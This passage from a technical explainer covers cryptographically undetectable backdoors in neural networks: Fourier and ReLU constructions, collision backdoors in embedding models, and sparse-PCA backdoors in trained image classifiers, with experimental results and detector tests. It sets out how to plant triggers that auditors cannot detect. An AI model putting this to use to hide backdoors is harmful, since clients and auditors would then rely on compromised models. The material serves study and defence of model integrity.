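Standard statistical tests do little better. The variance along the hidden direction differs from 1 by only an exponentially small amount in γ², so a search for directions of unusual variance finds nothing. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that does find the direction from such variances, but its running time grows like e^(γ²). Since γ² is 4k here, that time is exponential in k, the number of input values the trigger changes. A contractor who makes the trigger smaller therefore makes the direction easier for the auditor to find.

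### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

The failure of particular tests doesn't rule out a cleverer one. For that, the proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors.

The original problem, Learning With Errors, is to solve a system of linear equations in which the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock, and the right-hand side of every equation is slightly wrong. The elimination method taught in school would work if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them. Many lattice-based encryption schemes depend on this difficulty.

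The continuous version replaces the equations with pairs (y, z). Each y is a Gaussian vector, and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is just a random number between 0 and 1. The link to the backdoor is direct: keep only the pairs whose z is close to 1/2, and the remaining vectors y are Gaussian pancakes with layers at the half-integers.

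Bruna and colleagues proved that solving this problem would also solve hard lattice problems. Every lattice has a dual, the set of vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Suppose we know a point p near the dual lattice and want to find the dual vector q closest to it. Then p = q + r, where the offset r is unknown. For any lattice vector y, ⟨y, q⟩ is a whole number, so ⟨y, r⟩ has the same fractional part as ⟨y, p⟩, which we can compute. With some added noise, the pairs of y and this fraction become samples of Continuous Learning With Errors whose secret direction is that of r. An algorithm that solves the problem reveals r, and subtracting r from p gives q. A quantum procedure then uses this method of finding q to produce shorter lattice vectors, and repeats the process until they are short enough.

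The theorem requires γ to be at least twice the square root of the dimension, so the backdoor key has length 2√k. Under the theorem, an algorithm that worked on randomly generated pancakes would also solve every instance of the lattice problem, including the hardest. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from ordinary Learning With Errors. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), cryptographers have since built public-key encryption on Gaussian pancakes, which gives people another reason to attack them.

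An efficient detector for the backdoor would therefore distinguish pancakes from Gaussian vectors, which would solve Continuous Learning With Errors and the lattice problems its hardness is based on. This holds even if the auditor also receives the training data and the random numbers the contractor used.

The small errors are necessary because the lattice algorithm LLL could efficiently recover the key if every ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ were exactly a half-integer. The contractor therefore has to give the layers some thickness, which makes the reversal slightly imperfect.

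This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature backdoor. Every trigger adds the same key, ω, so a customer who subtracts the original application from the altered one obtains ω and can add it to any other application. The layers can also be placed at whole numbers instead of half-integers. In the version that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues teach, adding the key rotates every unit by a whole number of turns and leaves the output unchanged, so the key holder can produce two very different inputs that get the same output.

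### An implementation in ordinary Python

The construction existed mainly as a proof for four years. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether it needs specialised cryptographic software by building it with numpy and scipy, two standard Python numerical libraries.

The hard part was drawing the weights. The simpler method generates Gaussian vectors and discards those that do not land near a half-integer. This becomes slow as the tolerance tightens, and for keys with 32 or more nonzero entries, it can take 10 million to 100 million attempts to fill one network. The exact method avoids this problem by picking a layer at random and placing the vector inside it, without discarding any vectors.

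The main test network had 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key with 10 nonzero entries. It classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a clean network trained on the same data. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of predictions. The rest didn't flip because the program set the tolerance at 0.1. Multiplied by √1,200, this allows a shift of about 3.5 in the sum, enough to keep many predictions from flipping. With a tolerance of 0.001, the possible shift fell to about 0.035, and the key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of predictions, depending on the sampling method.

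A random fake key flipped about 49% of labels. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key. The result also means an outsider who tries a few random shifts can usually change a label without the real key.

They looked for traces of the backdoor by comparing the distribution of the weights with a Gaussian, checking for directions of unusual variance, and comparing the outputs of clean and backdoored networks on ordinary inputs. They found no difference at the 5% significance level in any of their six tests. They repeated the main comparisons in ten settings, with up to 128 inputs and with keys covering 8% to 50% of them. The differences did not grow as the keys covered more inputs. With the tighter tolerance, the real key flipped at least 99.9% of predictions in every setting.

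The experiment is good evidence that the backdoor is easy to build, but much weaker evidence that it is hard to find. Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on pairs of clean networks and again found no difference, but this only checks for false alarms. To show that the tests could catch a backdoor, they would have needed to run the tests on a network with a pattern known to be detectable. The networks were also far too small for the lattice argument to offer real protection. In the smallest setting, the key occupied 5 of 64 input positions, which can be chosen in only about 7.6 million ways. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes they used have no established cryptographic meaning. They also did not test an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

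### A spike of variance in a ReLU network

The other construction uses ReLU units, which are much more common than cosines in today's networks. A ReLU unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has t hidden units with random weights. It averages their outputs and returns +1 if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only parameter that training sets.

In a clean network, each unit's weight vector is drawn from N(0, I), the Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The contractor instead draws it from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), which has variance 1 + θ along a secret direction v and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. The vector v has length 1 and only k nonzero entries. To trigger the backdoor, the contractor replaces the input x with x + λv, where λ is larger than 1/θ.

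For an input of length 1, each unit's sum has variance close to 1, so the average ReLU output is about 0.40. The trigger raises the variance to about 1 + λ²(1 + θ). With θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, the variance is 14.5 and the average output rises to about 1.52, well above any sensible threshold. The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals.

Most of the trigger's effect, however, comes from its length. Adding 3 to any single input number, in a clean network or a backdoored one, raises the average to about 1.26, which also crosses the threshold. The secret direction adds only about a fifth to what an outsider can achieve with a change of the same length. The trigger is also conspicuous. If v has 50 equal-sized entries among 10,000 inputs, it shifts each of those 50 numbers by 0.42, when a typical number in an input of length 1 is about 0.01. The network also barely distinguishes between customers,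 because nearly every clean input of length 1 gives an average close to 0.40. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction "preliminary", and its main value is to show that a different hard problem can hide a backdoor.

### Looking for 50 entries among 10,000

That problem is sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method of finding the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. In sparse PCA, the task is to decide whether t vectors come from N(0, I) or from N(0, I + θvvᵀ) for some unknown v with k nonzero entries. An auditor who examines the hidden layer faces this same task, with one vector for each unit.

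Take d = 10,000 inputs, t = 10,000 units, k = 50 and θ = 0.5, and let every nonzero entry of v be 1/√50 or −1/√50. The auditor then has 100 million weights to examine.

| Test | Variance the backdoor produces | Largest variance by chance in clean weights | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA, over all directions | 1.5 | About 4 | Small |
| Each input position separately | 1.01 | 1.05 to 1.06 | Small |
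| Every possible pattern of 50 entries | 1.5 | At most about 1.42 | About 10¹³⁵ sets of positions |

Ordinary PCA fails because there are too many possible directions. With as many dimensions as vectors, some directions have a measured variance near 4 by chance, so PCA can't pick out the secret direction, whose true variance is only 1.5. In general, the secret direction stands out only if θ exceeds √(d/t), which is 1 here.

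Checking input positions one at a time avoids this problem but weakens the signal. The extra variance of 0.5 is spread over 50 positions, so each has a true variance of 1.01. A variance measured from 10,000 vectors is typically off by 0.014, and the largest of 10,000 such measurements is usually between 1.05 and 1.06 even without a backdoor.

Trying every pattern would work, because the right one has a measured variance of 1.5, give or take 0.02, while the best pattern in clean weights reaches at most about 1.42. But there are about 3 × 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 positions from 10,000, before counting the possible signs of the entries. A billion computers, each checking a billion sets of positions a second, would take around 10¹¹⁰ years.

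The failure of two quick tests illustrates the difficulty of detecting the backdoor but does not prove it, and better tests exist. One of these, covariance thresholding, looks at pairs of positions. The weights at any two of the 50 secret positions have a covariance of 0.01 or −0.01, so they rise and fall very slightly together or in opposition. Chance produces values of about the same size for any pair, and only 1,225 of the 50 million pairs carry the signal. The method sets all small covariances to zero and applies PCA to the rest. *Sparse PCA* (2020) gives conditions under which it succeeds. Ignoring constant factors, these allow k up to √d/2, which is exactly 50 here, and require about 13,900 vectors, while the example has 10,000. The example is therefore close to the limit of what efficient methods can already detect. A contractor could make the backdoor harder to detect by lowering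 θ, but would then need a longer trigger.

*BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) still describes covariance thresholding as the best known polynomial-time algorithm. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) puts the general boundary for efficient methods near θ = k/√t, which is 0.5 in the example. With unlimited computing power, detection becomes possible near √(k log d / t), or about 0.21. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019) calls the range between these two values "possible but hard".

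### Why researchers believe that sparse PCA is hard

The argument that these backdoors are hard to detect relies on the planted clique problem. Among N people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then secretly pick K of them and make them all acquainted, forming a group called a clique. The problem is to decide whether this has happened. Among 10,000 people, chance alone rarely produces a clique of more than about 27, so a long enough search would find a planted clique of 50. But known efficient algorithms need K to be on the order of √N, which is 100 here.

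Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, were the first to show that a sufficiently good efficient test for sparse directions would also find planted cliques. Their result concerned tests that have to work for a broad family of distributions, while the backdoor uses exactly Gaussian weights, a case that Brennan and Bresler dealt with. They start from the table of who knows whom, in which a clique appears as a block of 1s where the members' rows and columns meet. The covariances of sparse PCA vectors also form a table with such a block, at the nonzero positions of v. They turn the first table into one of the second kind, then generate vectors with those covariances. Running a sparse PCA detector on these vectors shows whether the original table contains a planted clique.

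They also found that for very sparse v, even a mild improvement on the known algorithms would make it possible to detect cliques far smaller than √N, so hardness in that range doesn't depend on √N being the exact limit for detecting cliques.

No one has proved that planted clique is hard. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √N, and that several broad families of algorithms provably fail. This is serious evidence, but the lattice assumption behind the Fourier backdoor has firmer support, because an efficient detector for that backdoor would solve even the hardest lattice instances. The planted clique conjecture covers only random graphs, and a search can already solve the problem in time N^(O(log N)), slower than polynomial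 but far faster than exponential.

### An advantage that is small but not negligible

The ReLU backdoor also does not meet the strict definition of white-box undetectability. An auditor could add up the squares of all 100 million weights in the example. In a clean network the total is about 100 million, give or take 14,000. The backdoor adds 0.5 for each unit, or 5,000 in total, which is about a third of the normal variation. Guessing "backdoored" whenever the total is above 100,002,500 gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.14.

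If d and t grow together while θ stays at 0.5, this advantage does not shrink. Goldwasser and colleagues state that the two kinds of weights are computationally indistinguishable for θ up to a constant, but under the strict definition this one sum distinguishes them for any fixed θ. The advantage shrinks if θ falls as the network grows, which θ must do to stay below k/√t when v is very sparse. But it shrinks only like a power of d. With t = d and k = d^0.4, for instance, a θ near the boundary gives an advantage of roughly 1/d^0.1, while a negligible advantage must fall faster than every inverse power of d. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which applies sparse PCA to pretrained image classifiers, states its hardness assumption in the weaker form, requiring only that the advantage tend to zero.

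### One hidden layer and no further training

Both proofs depend on the hidden weights staying exactly as the contractor drew them. Most networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, starting from random values. Neither proof shows that a backdoor planted in those starting values would still work, or stay undetectable, after training.

A client could also take a finished Fourier network and train all of its weights a little further, which could disrupt the reversal. With a key of length 20, moving a unit's weights by 0.0125 along the key's direction adds a quarter turn to that unit's shift, and its cosine no longer reverses. But there is no particular reason to expect training on clean data to push the weights in that direction, so the backdoor might survive. Goldwasser and colleagues proved persistence only for signature backdoors and left the question open for both of these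 constructions. Collins and colleagues did not test it either, although they note that doing so would only require more experiments with their software.

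## Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot detect

The two 2022 backdoors in random weights escape only auditors with limited computing power. If the network has enough hidden units, an auditor who could try every direction would find the thin layers or the extra variance, which honest weights almost never contain. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov and colleagues plant a vector that the network's first layer almost cancels. Nearly every clean network of the right shape also has such vectors, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The dishonest contractor knows one because it chose the vector first and built the layer around it. An auditor who found the vector by brute force would still not know whether anyone had planted it.

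### Distant inputs with nearly the same output

This backdoor produces collisions, which are pairs of distant inputs with nearly the same output. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe this goal as the dual of making a small change to the input flip the output.

Collisions matter most in embedding models, which turn an image or text into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. Other software then compares the lists to decide whether two items match. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that an attacker could use collisions to cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. In a plain classifier, collisions would matter little, because any two pictures of boots already get the same label.

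The contractor can add a fixed pattern, the backdoor key, to any input, and the altered input then collides with the original, but it cannot make two arbitrary images collide. Whether a contractor could gain stronger control is an open question.

### Three constraints on the network

The network computes M(x) = g(Ax), where A is the first layer and g stands for all the others.

The first constraint is that A is random, frozen and compressing. It is a table of m rows and n columns of independent Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n, so it turns n input numbers into m. Training adjusts only the later layers. Random projections of this kind are a standard way to shrink data. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 guarantees that they roughly preserve distances within any set of points that is not too large, provided the points are chosen without looking at the matrix. *Adaptive Robustness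 of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an adversary picks the points after seeing the matrix, and the backdoor is based on its results.

The later layers must neither collapse nor blow up distances. For some positive numbers α and β, any two vectors u and v that leave the first layer must satisfy

α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

where ‖ ‖ means length. The ratio β/α is the distortion. The upper limit carries the contractor's collisions through to the output, and the lower limit stops outsiders from finding easy collisions in the later layers. Ordinary ReLU units break the lower limit because they turn every negative sum into 0. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by a small number such as 0.01, respect it. Every layer after the first must also keep the same width or get wider, since a narrowing layer sends some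 differences to zero. The theorem sets no fixed limit on depth, whereas the 2022 proofs cover only one hidden layer.

Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Without this rule, anyone could produce perfect collisions. Because A has more columns than rows, basic algebra is enough to find a nonzero vector v with Av = 0, and adding v to an input x leaves Ax unchanged. But v generally has fractional entries. If they are rounded, Av is generally no longer zero, and if v is scaled up until they are nearly whole, they become too large for the allowed range.

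### Choosing the vector before the matrix

Suppose the first layer has a single row, with weights 1.21, −0.48, 0.42 and 0.30. Raising any one input by 1 moves the output by at least 0.30. Raising the first two inputs by 1 and lowering the last two by 1 moves it by only 0.01, because 1.21 − 0.48 − 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.01, so the vector (+1, +1, −1, −1) is a good key for this row. A key for a whole layer has to work for all m rows at once.

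The contractor first picks the key, a random vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1. It then draws each row a of the matrix so that the product ⟨a, z⟩ lies between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is a small tolerance. For an honest row, this product typically has size about √n.

The contractor could draw honest rows and discard the unsuitable ones, but this would take far too long for a tiny κ. Instead, the contractor draws a target b from a bell curve cut off at ±κ√n, draws an honest Gaussian row, and corrects it. If the row's product with z is s, subtracting (s − b)/n times z makes the product exactly b. With a million inputs, this correction changes each weight by about 0.001.

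The contractor then trains the rest of the network in the agreed way. To use the backdoor, it replaces x with x + z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is tiny, the first layer's output barely changes, and the limit on g keeps the final output close too. As with the Fourier backdoor, the same key works for every input, so one altered input and its original reveal the key.

### Why some matrices turn up too often

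The planted matrix does not have exactly the honest distribution, even though it is a Gaussian matrix chosen to suit a random z. The distributions differ because some matrices have more solutions than others, where a solution is a ±1 vector nearly orthogonal to every row.

Suppose honest sampling produces only two matrices, equally often, one with 2 solutions and the other with 6. A contractor who starts from a random solution reaches the second matrix three times as often as the first, so the odds change from 50–50 to 25–75 and the total variation distance is 0.25. If the matrices had 98 and 102 solutions, the odds would be 49–51 and the distance only 0.01.

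In general, the planting procedure produces each matrix with probability proportional to its probability under honest sampling times N, the number of solutions it has. The total variation distance between the planted and honest distributions is half the average relative gap between N and its mean over honest matrices. To show that this distance is small, Bogdanov and colleagues have to prove that N hardly varies from one honest matrix to the next.

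They do this by comparing the average of N², which counts pairs of solutions, with the square of the average of N. The two would be equal if whether one vector is a solution were independent of whether another is. This holds for two ±1 vectors that agree in exactly half their positions, because their products with a Gaussian row are independent. Otherwise the products have some correlation ρ, and a row that meets the condition for one vector is more likely to meet it for the other, by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over m rows the factor is at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). For two random vectors ρ is usually around 1/√n, so the factor is about 1 + m/(2n). The relative variance of N is therefore of order m/n, and the total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes quickly as m grows.

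Nearly identical vectors have a much larger factor, but they are too rare to matter as long as κ is not too small. There are 2ⁿ candidate vectors, and each satisfies all m rows with probability about (0.8κ)^m, so we can expect an honest matrix to have a solution only if κ is at least about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). If the contractor used a much smaller κ, a planted matrix would still have its key as a solution, but an honest matrix would almost certainly have none. An auditor with unlimited computing power could then tell them apart by exhaustive search.

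An auditor can measure the remaining difference, but it reveals little about a single network. Planting removes nearly all of each row's component along z, which lowers the expected sum of the squared weights by about 1 per row. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, an honest layer's sum is about a billion, give or take 45,000, and planting lowers it by about 1,000. An auditor who guesses from this sum has an advantage of about 0.009. To reach 98% confidence with this test, the auditor would need about 32,000 separately planted networks from the same contractor. The proof shows that no other test can improve on this advantage by more than a logarithmic factor. Inspecting the later layers doesn't help either, because the contractor computes them from A in the same way an honest trainer would.

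### Why an outsider cannot find the vector

For a single row, finding z means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums, a classic problem called number partitioning. With m rows, the same split has to nearly balance all m lists.

An honest matrix should have far better splits than anyone can find efficiently. At a million inputs and a thousand rows, it should have solutions down to a κ of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹, but the best efficient algorithms for ±1 vectors reach only about √(m/n), which is 0.03. One of them goes through the columns in order and gives each the sign that keeps the running total shortest. Bogdanov and colleagues showed in 2025 that allowing whole numbers up to B improves the result by a factor of about B, which is far too little to close the gap.

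The evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better comes from lattices. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, showed how to use a solver for random matrices to find short vectors in any lattice:

1. Start with any description of the lattice, given as a set of basis vectors, and draw many random Gaussian vectors, wide enough that their positions within the lattice's repeating cell look uniform.
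2. Write those positions as fractions of the basis vectors. The fractions form a random matrix, whatever the lattice was.
3. Ask the solver for a ±1 vector that this matrix nearly cancels.
4. Add and subtract the Gaussian vectors according to those signs. The total lies very close to a lattice point, and the solver's small leftover error gives the exact correction.

The resulting lattice vector is shorter than the basis vectors because the Gaussian vectors were fairly short and the correction is tiny. An efficient solver would therefore break the same kind of lattice assumption as a detector for the Fourier backdoor would. The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to whole-number vectors with entries up to B, for κ well below 1/(B√n).

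An outsider who found a collision would break this assumption. If x₁ and x₂ give nearly the same output, the lower limit on g means that Ax₁ and Ax₂ are close, so x₁ − x₂ is a whole-number vector that A maps close to zero. However, the theorem concerns honest matrices, while the outsider holds a planted one. A total variation distance of 0.01 would allow an attack that works on 1% of planted matrices and on no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues exclude this possibility by bounding the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of difference. Under their bound, an attack that succeeds on a fraction p of planted matrices must succeed on roughly p² of honest ones. An attack that works on 1% of planted matrices would therefore work on about 0.01% of honest ones, which the lattice assumption also rules out.

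### Backdoor strength

A key is worth having only if it does something that outsiders cannot do without it. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with the backdoor strength:

strength = (smallest output gap an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output gap between x and x + z)

The outsider may choose any pair of distinct inputs, while the key has to work for every x. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder a real advantage. The key holder's gap is at most about β√(nm) × 2^(−n/m), and the lattice assumption keeps the outsider's gap above roughly α, so the strength is at least about

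2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

ignoring constants and a small power of m. It grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

The 2022 Fourier backdoor is weak by this standard. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that its strength is below 1, so an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key allows. A random shift of length 1 is enough to scramble every cosine, whereas a key with 100 nonzero entries has length 20. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the hidden key is of little use to an attacker.

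### The formulas at two sizes

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. The frozen first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns, and a penalty during training kept the later layers approximately distance-preserving. A linear classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so a network can satisfy these constraints and still learn something useful.

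Changing a pixel value by 1 is hardly visible, so they added a multiple of z instead. They also moved all pixel values towards grey to keep the altered images within range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the embedding of an ankle boot covered in the pattern is much closer to the original boot's embedding than another ankle boot's is.

The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. The table compares this size with a much larger first layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

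| Quantity | 784 inputs, 256 rows | 1,000,000 inputs, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical distance, √(m/n) | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 2^(n/m) | 8 | 10³⁰¹ |
| Guaranteed strength before distortion, 2^(n/m)/√(nm) | 0.02 | 3 × 10²⁹⁶ |

In the small network, the sum of squared weights alone gives an auditor an advantage of about 0.16. A contractor who wanted honest matrices to contain similar vectors could not set κ below about 0.15. Adding z would then move the first layer's output about a twelfth as far as a random change of the same size. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, depending on the parameters, they can bring colliding embeddings orders of magnitude closer together than other pairs in the same class, but they leave precise estimates of the distance at concrete sizes to future work. In the small network, a κ small enough to bring embeddings that close lies outside the statistical guarantee.

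With a million inputs and a thousand rows, the guarantee is very large and holds through many layers. A layer of leaky ReLU units with the usual slope of 0.01 for negative inputs can multiply the distortion by up to 100, so 31 such layers multiply it by at most 10⁶², not counting any distortion their weights add.

Ordinary number formats impose a tighter limit. The theorem allows weights with as many digits as the construction needs, and a κ of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ needs around 300 decimal places. Standard 32-bit weights carry about seven significant digits, so rounding to that format would leave κ at roughly 10⁻⁸. Even then, the key would cancel the matrix about a million times better than the best known efficient algorithms can.

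### Attacks on the hidden vector

Bogdanov and colleagues also tried to recover planted vectors, or find others as good, in single layers with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The first attack picks the shortest column of the matrix, the second is the column-by-column algorithm described above, and the third finds an exact real-valued solution to Av = 0 and keeps only the signs of its entries. They ran the second and third attacks 100 times each and kept the best result.

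| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Signs of a real solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Lower numbers mean better cancellation, and the planted vector beat the best attack by a factor of several hundred million. But these layers had a κ of about 10⁻⁹, while honest matrices of these sizes should have no solutions with κ below about 0.001 for 10 rows or 0.12 for 30. At those larger values, the planted vector's lead would shrink to a factor of roughly 150 with 10 rows, 9 with 20 and 3 with 30. The experiment therefore supports a different claim from the theorem's, because backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable, as Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that such backdoors may still be computationally undetectable,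 though nobody has proved this.

The fourth attack was LLL, the lattice algorithm that can also recover an overly precise Fourier key. It finds the planted vector when κ is extremely small. In tests with up to 50 columns and about three columns per row, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10⁻⁵ for m = 15 rows. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat LLL in larger layers, although an attacker could avoid these errors by using exact arithmetic, which is slower.

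They also used a standard test of a distribution's shape to check whether the rows of a planted matrix looked Gaussian, and found no significant deviation. This is weak evidence, because planting barely affects the shape. It slightly lowers the variance, which the test does not measure.

### Proof of who trained a model

An honest developer could use the same construction to prove ownership of a model. The developer trains the model with a planted z and keeps z secret. In a dispute, the developer reveals z, and anyone can check the claim with two queries by comparing the model's outputs on z and on an all-zeros input. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else could have produced a vector that passes. Revealing z lets others repeat the proof, so it works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the developer prove many times that it knows z without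 revealing z.

The construction depends on the contractor choosing z before A, so a client who worries about a planted vector can take that choice away. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes a general remedy in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the contractor gives a cryptographic proof of honest training, though such proofs are still too inefficient for large models. For this backdoor, the client could do without the proof by drawing A itself, giving it to the contractor, and checking that the same frozen matrix comes back. The contractor would then be in the same position as an outsider, and the lattice assumption that otherwise protects the contractor's key would protect the client.

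## Backdoors in ordinary trained image classifiers

The backdoors in random weights all need a layer that training never changes, and few of the models people download have one. Training changes every layer of a typical image classifier from a public repository, and nobody can write down the distribution of the resulting weights. In May 2026, two research groups tried to extend the guarantee to such models. They worked with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and Vision Transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. Both groups used the spike of variance from the 2022 ReLU construction. Bogdanov and colleagues say the two attacks target more practical settings than their own work does, but under different assumptions and with "computational or empirical notions of undetectability".

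### A signal covered by noise

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues treat a trained classifier as two parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. The attacker edits only the fully connected layers.

The attacker first picks a secret direction s in the space of features, with few nonzero entries. It then chooses some of the layer's units and changes each one's list of weights:

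new weights = pretrained weights + η + ξs

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance τ², drawn separately for every weight. The coefficient ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn once per unit, so ξs moves all of the unit's weights along the secret direction s. The features of an ordinary image should have only a small component along s, so this has little effect on the unit's sum. A triggered image has a large component along s, which changes each unit's sum by ξ times that component.

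Suppose the trigger raises the component along s by 5, and three classes have coefficients of 2, 0.5 and −1. Their scores shift by 10, 2.5 and −5, so the first class gains at least 7.5 points on each of the others. The attacker ensures that the target class has the largest coefficient. If the network has several fully connected layers, the units with the largest positive coefficients in one layer define the secret direction for the next, and the signal passes through to the output.

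The trigger is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to any image. The attacker uses gradient descent to search for a pattern that moves the encoder's output as far as possible along s while changing each pixel value by at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### The pretrained model plus noise

The noise η is added only for the proof and does not help the attack. The proof requires a reference distribution, but a pretrained network is a single fixed set of numbers, so Choudhary and colleagues use the pretrained model plus noise as the reference. A model in this distribution has the same η on the same units, but no ξs.

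Such models are clean only if the noise does not change their behaviour, which a margin condition is meant to guarantee. A classifier's margin on an image is the gap between its highest score and the runner-up. If "cat" scores 7 and "dog" scores 4, the margin is 3, and noise that moves each score by less than 1.5 cannot put "dog" ahead. The proof assumes that nearly all images from the ordinary distribution have a margin of at least some number γ, and that the noise moves every score by less than γ/2. The noisy model then gives the same label as the original on every image with a margin of at least γ.

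### From sparse PCA to a whole network

To show that no efficient detector can separate noisy models from backdoored ones, the proof turns the sparse PCA problem into a model inspection:

1. Take a batch of vectors that are either pure Gaussian noise or have extra variance along one hidden sparse direction, with one vector for each unit to be edited.
2. Multiply each vector by τ and add it to that unit's pretrained weights.
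3. Run the detector on the resulting network and report its answer.

Pure noise vectors produce exactly a reference model, and vectors with a spike of strength θ = σ²/τ² produce exactly a backdoored one, so a detector with a real advantage would solve sparse PCA. Having the original weights does not help, since they are the same in both cases. As with the ReLU construction, the detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers widen but need not be negligible.

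For several layers, the proof uses a chain of models in which the backdoor covers no layers, then the first, then the first two, and so on. A detector that can tell the first model from the last must be able to tell some neighbouring pair apart. This part of the proof is less solid because the secret direction in the second layer depends on the coefficients in the first, while the vectors from the sparse PCA problem have their own hidden direction, which does not match. Choudhary and colleagues answer that noticing the mismatch would require recovering the first layer's coefficients, which no efficient algorithm could do. That is plausible, but a detector might pick up a weak correlation with a secret that it cannot recover. The problem affects only one of the three architectures they tested, because the other two have a single fully connected layer.

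### Results in nine configurations

The three architectures were a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a larger one (ResNet-18), and a Vision Transformer (ViT). Choudhary and colleagues trained each on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographed digits) and on GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign), with ten random seeds per combination. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class.

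| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
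| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack works very well on CIFAR-10 and less reliably elsewhere. On the traffic signs, its success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points across seeds. Choudhary and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 8.5 points, although their nine results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The edited weights matter, since the same triggers reached the target class 83% of the time on the backdoored networks and only about 7% of the time on the original ones, averaged over the nine configurations.

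Fine-tuning trained the fully connected layers for 20 more passes over a few hundred clean images. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in two configurations but had little effect in three. Accuracy recovered much faster than the backdoor faded, so a client who judged the repair by accuracy would think it had succeeded. After one pass, the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, while the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

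Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors on ten backdoored models and ten reference models per configuration. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that inputs can be moved into with an unusually small change. FeatureRE searches for triggers through the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall.

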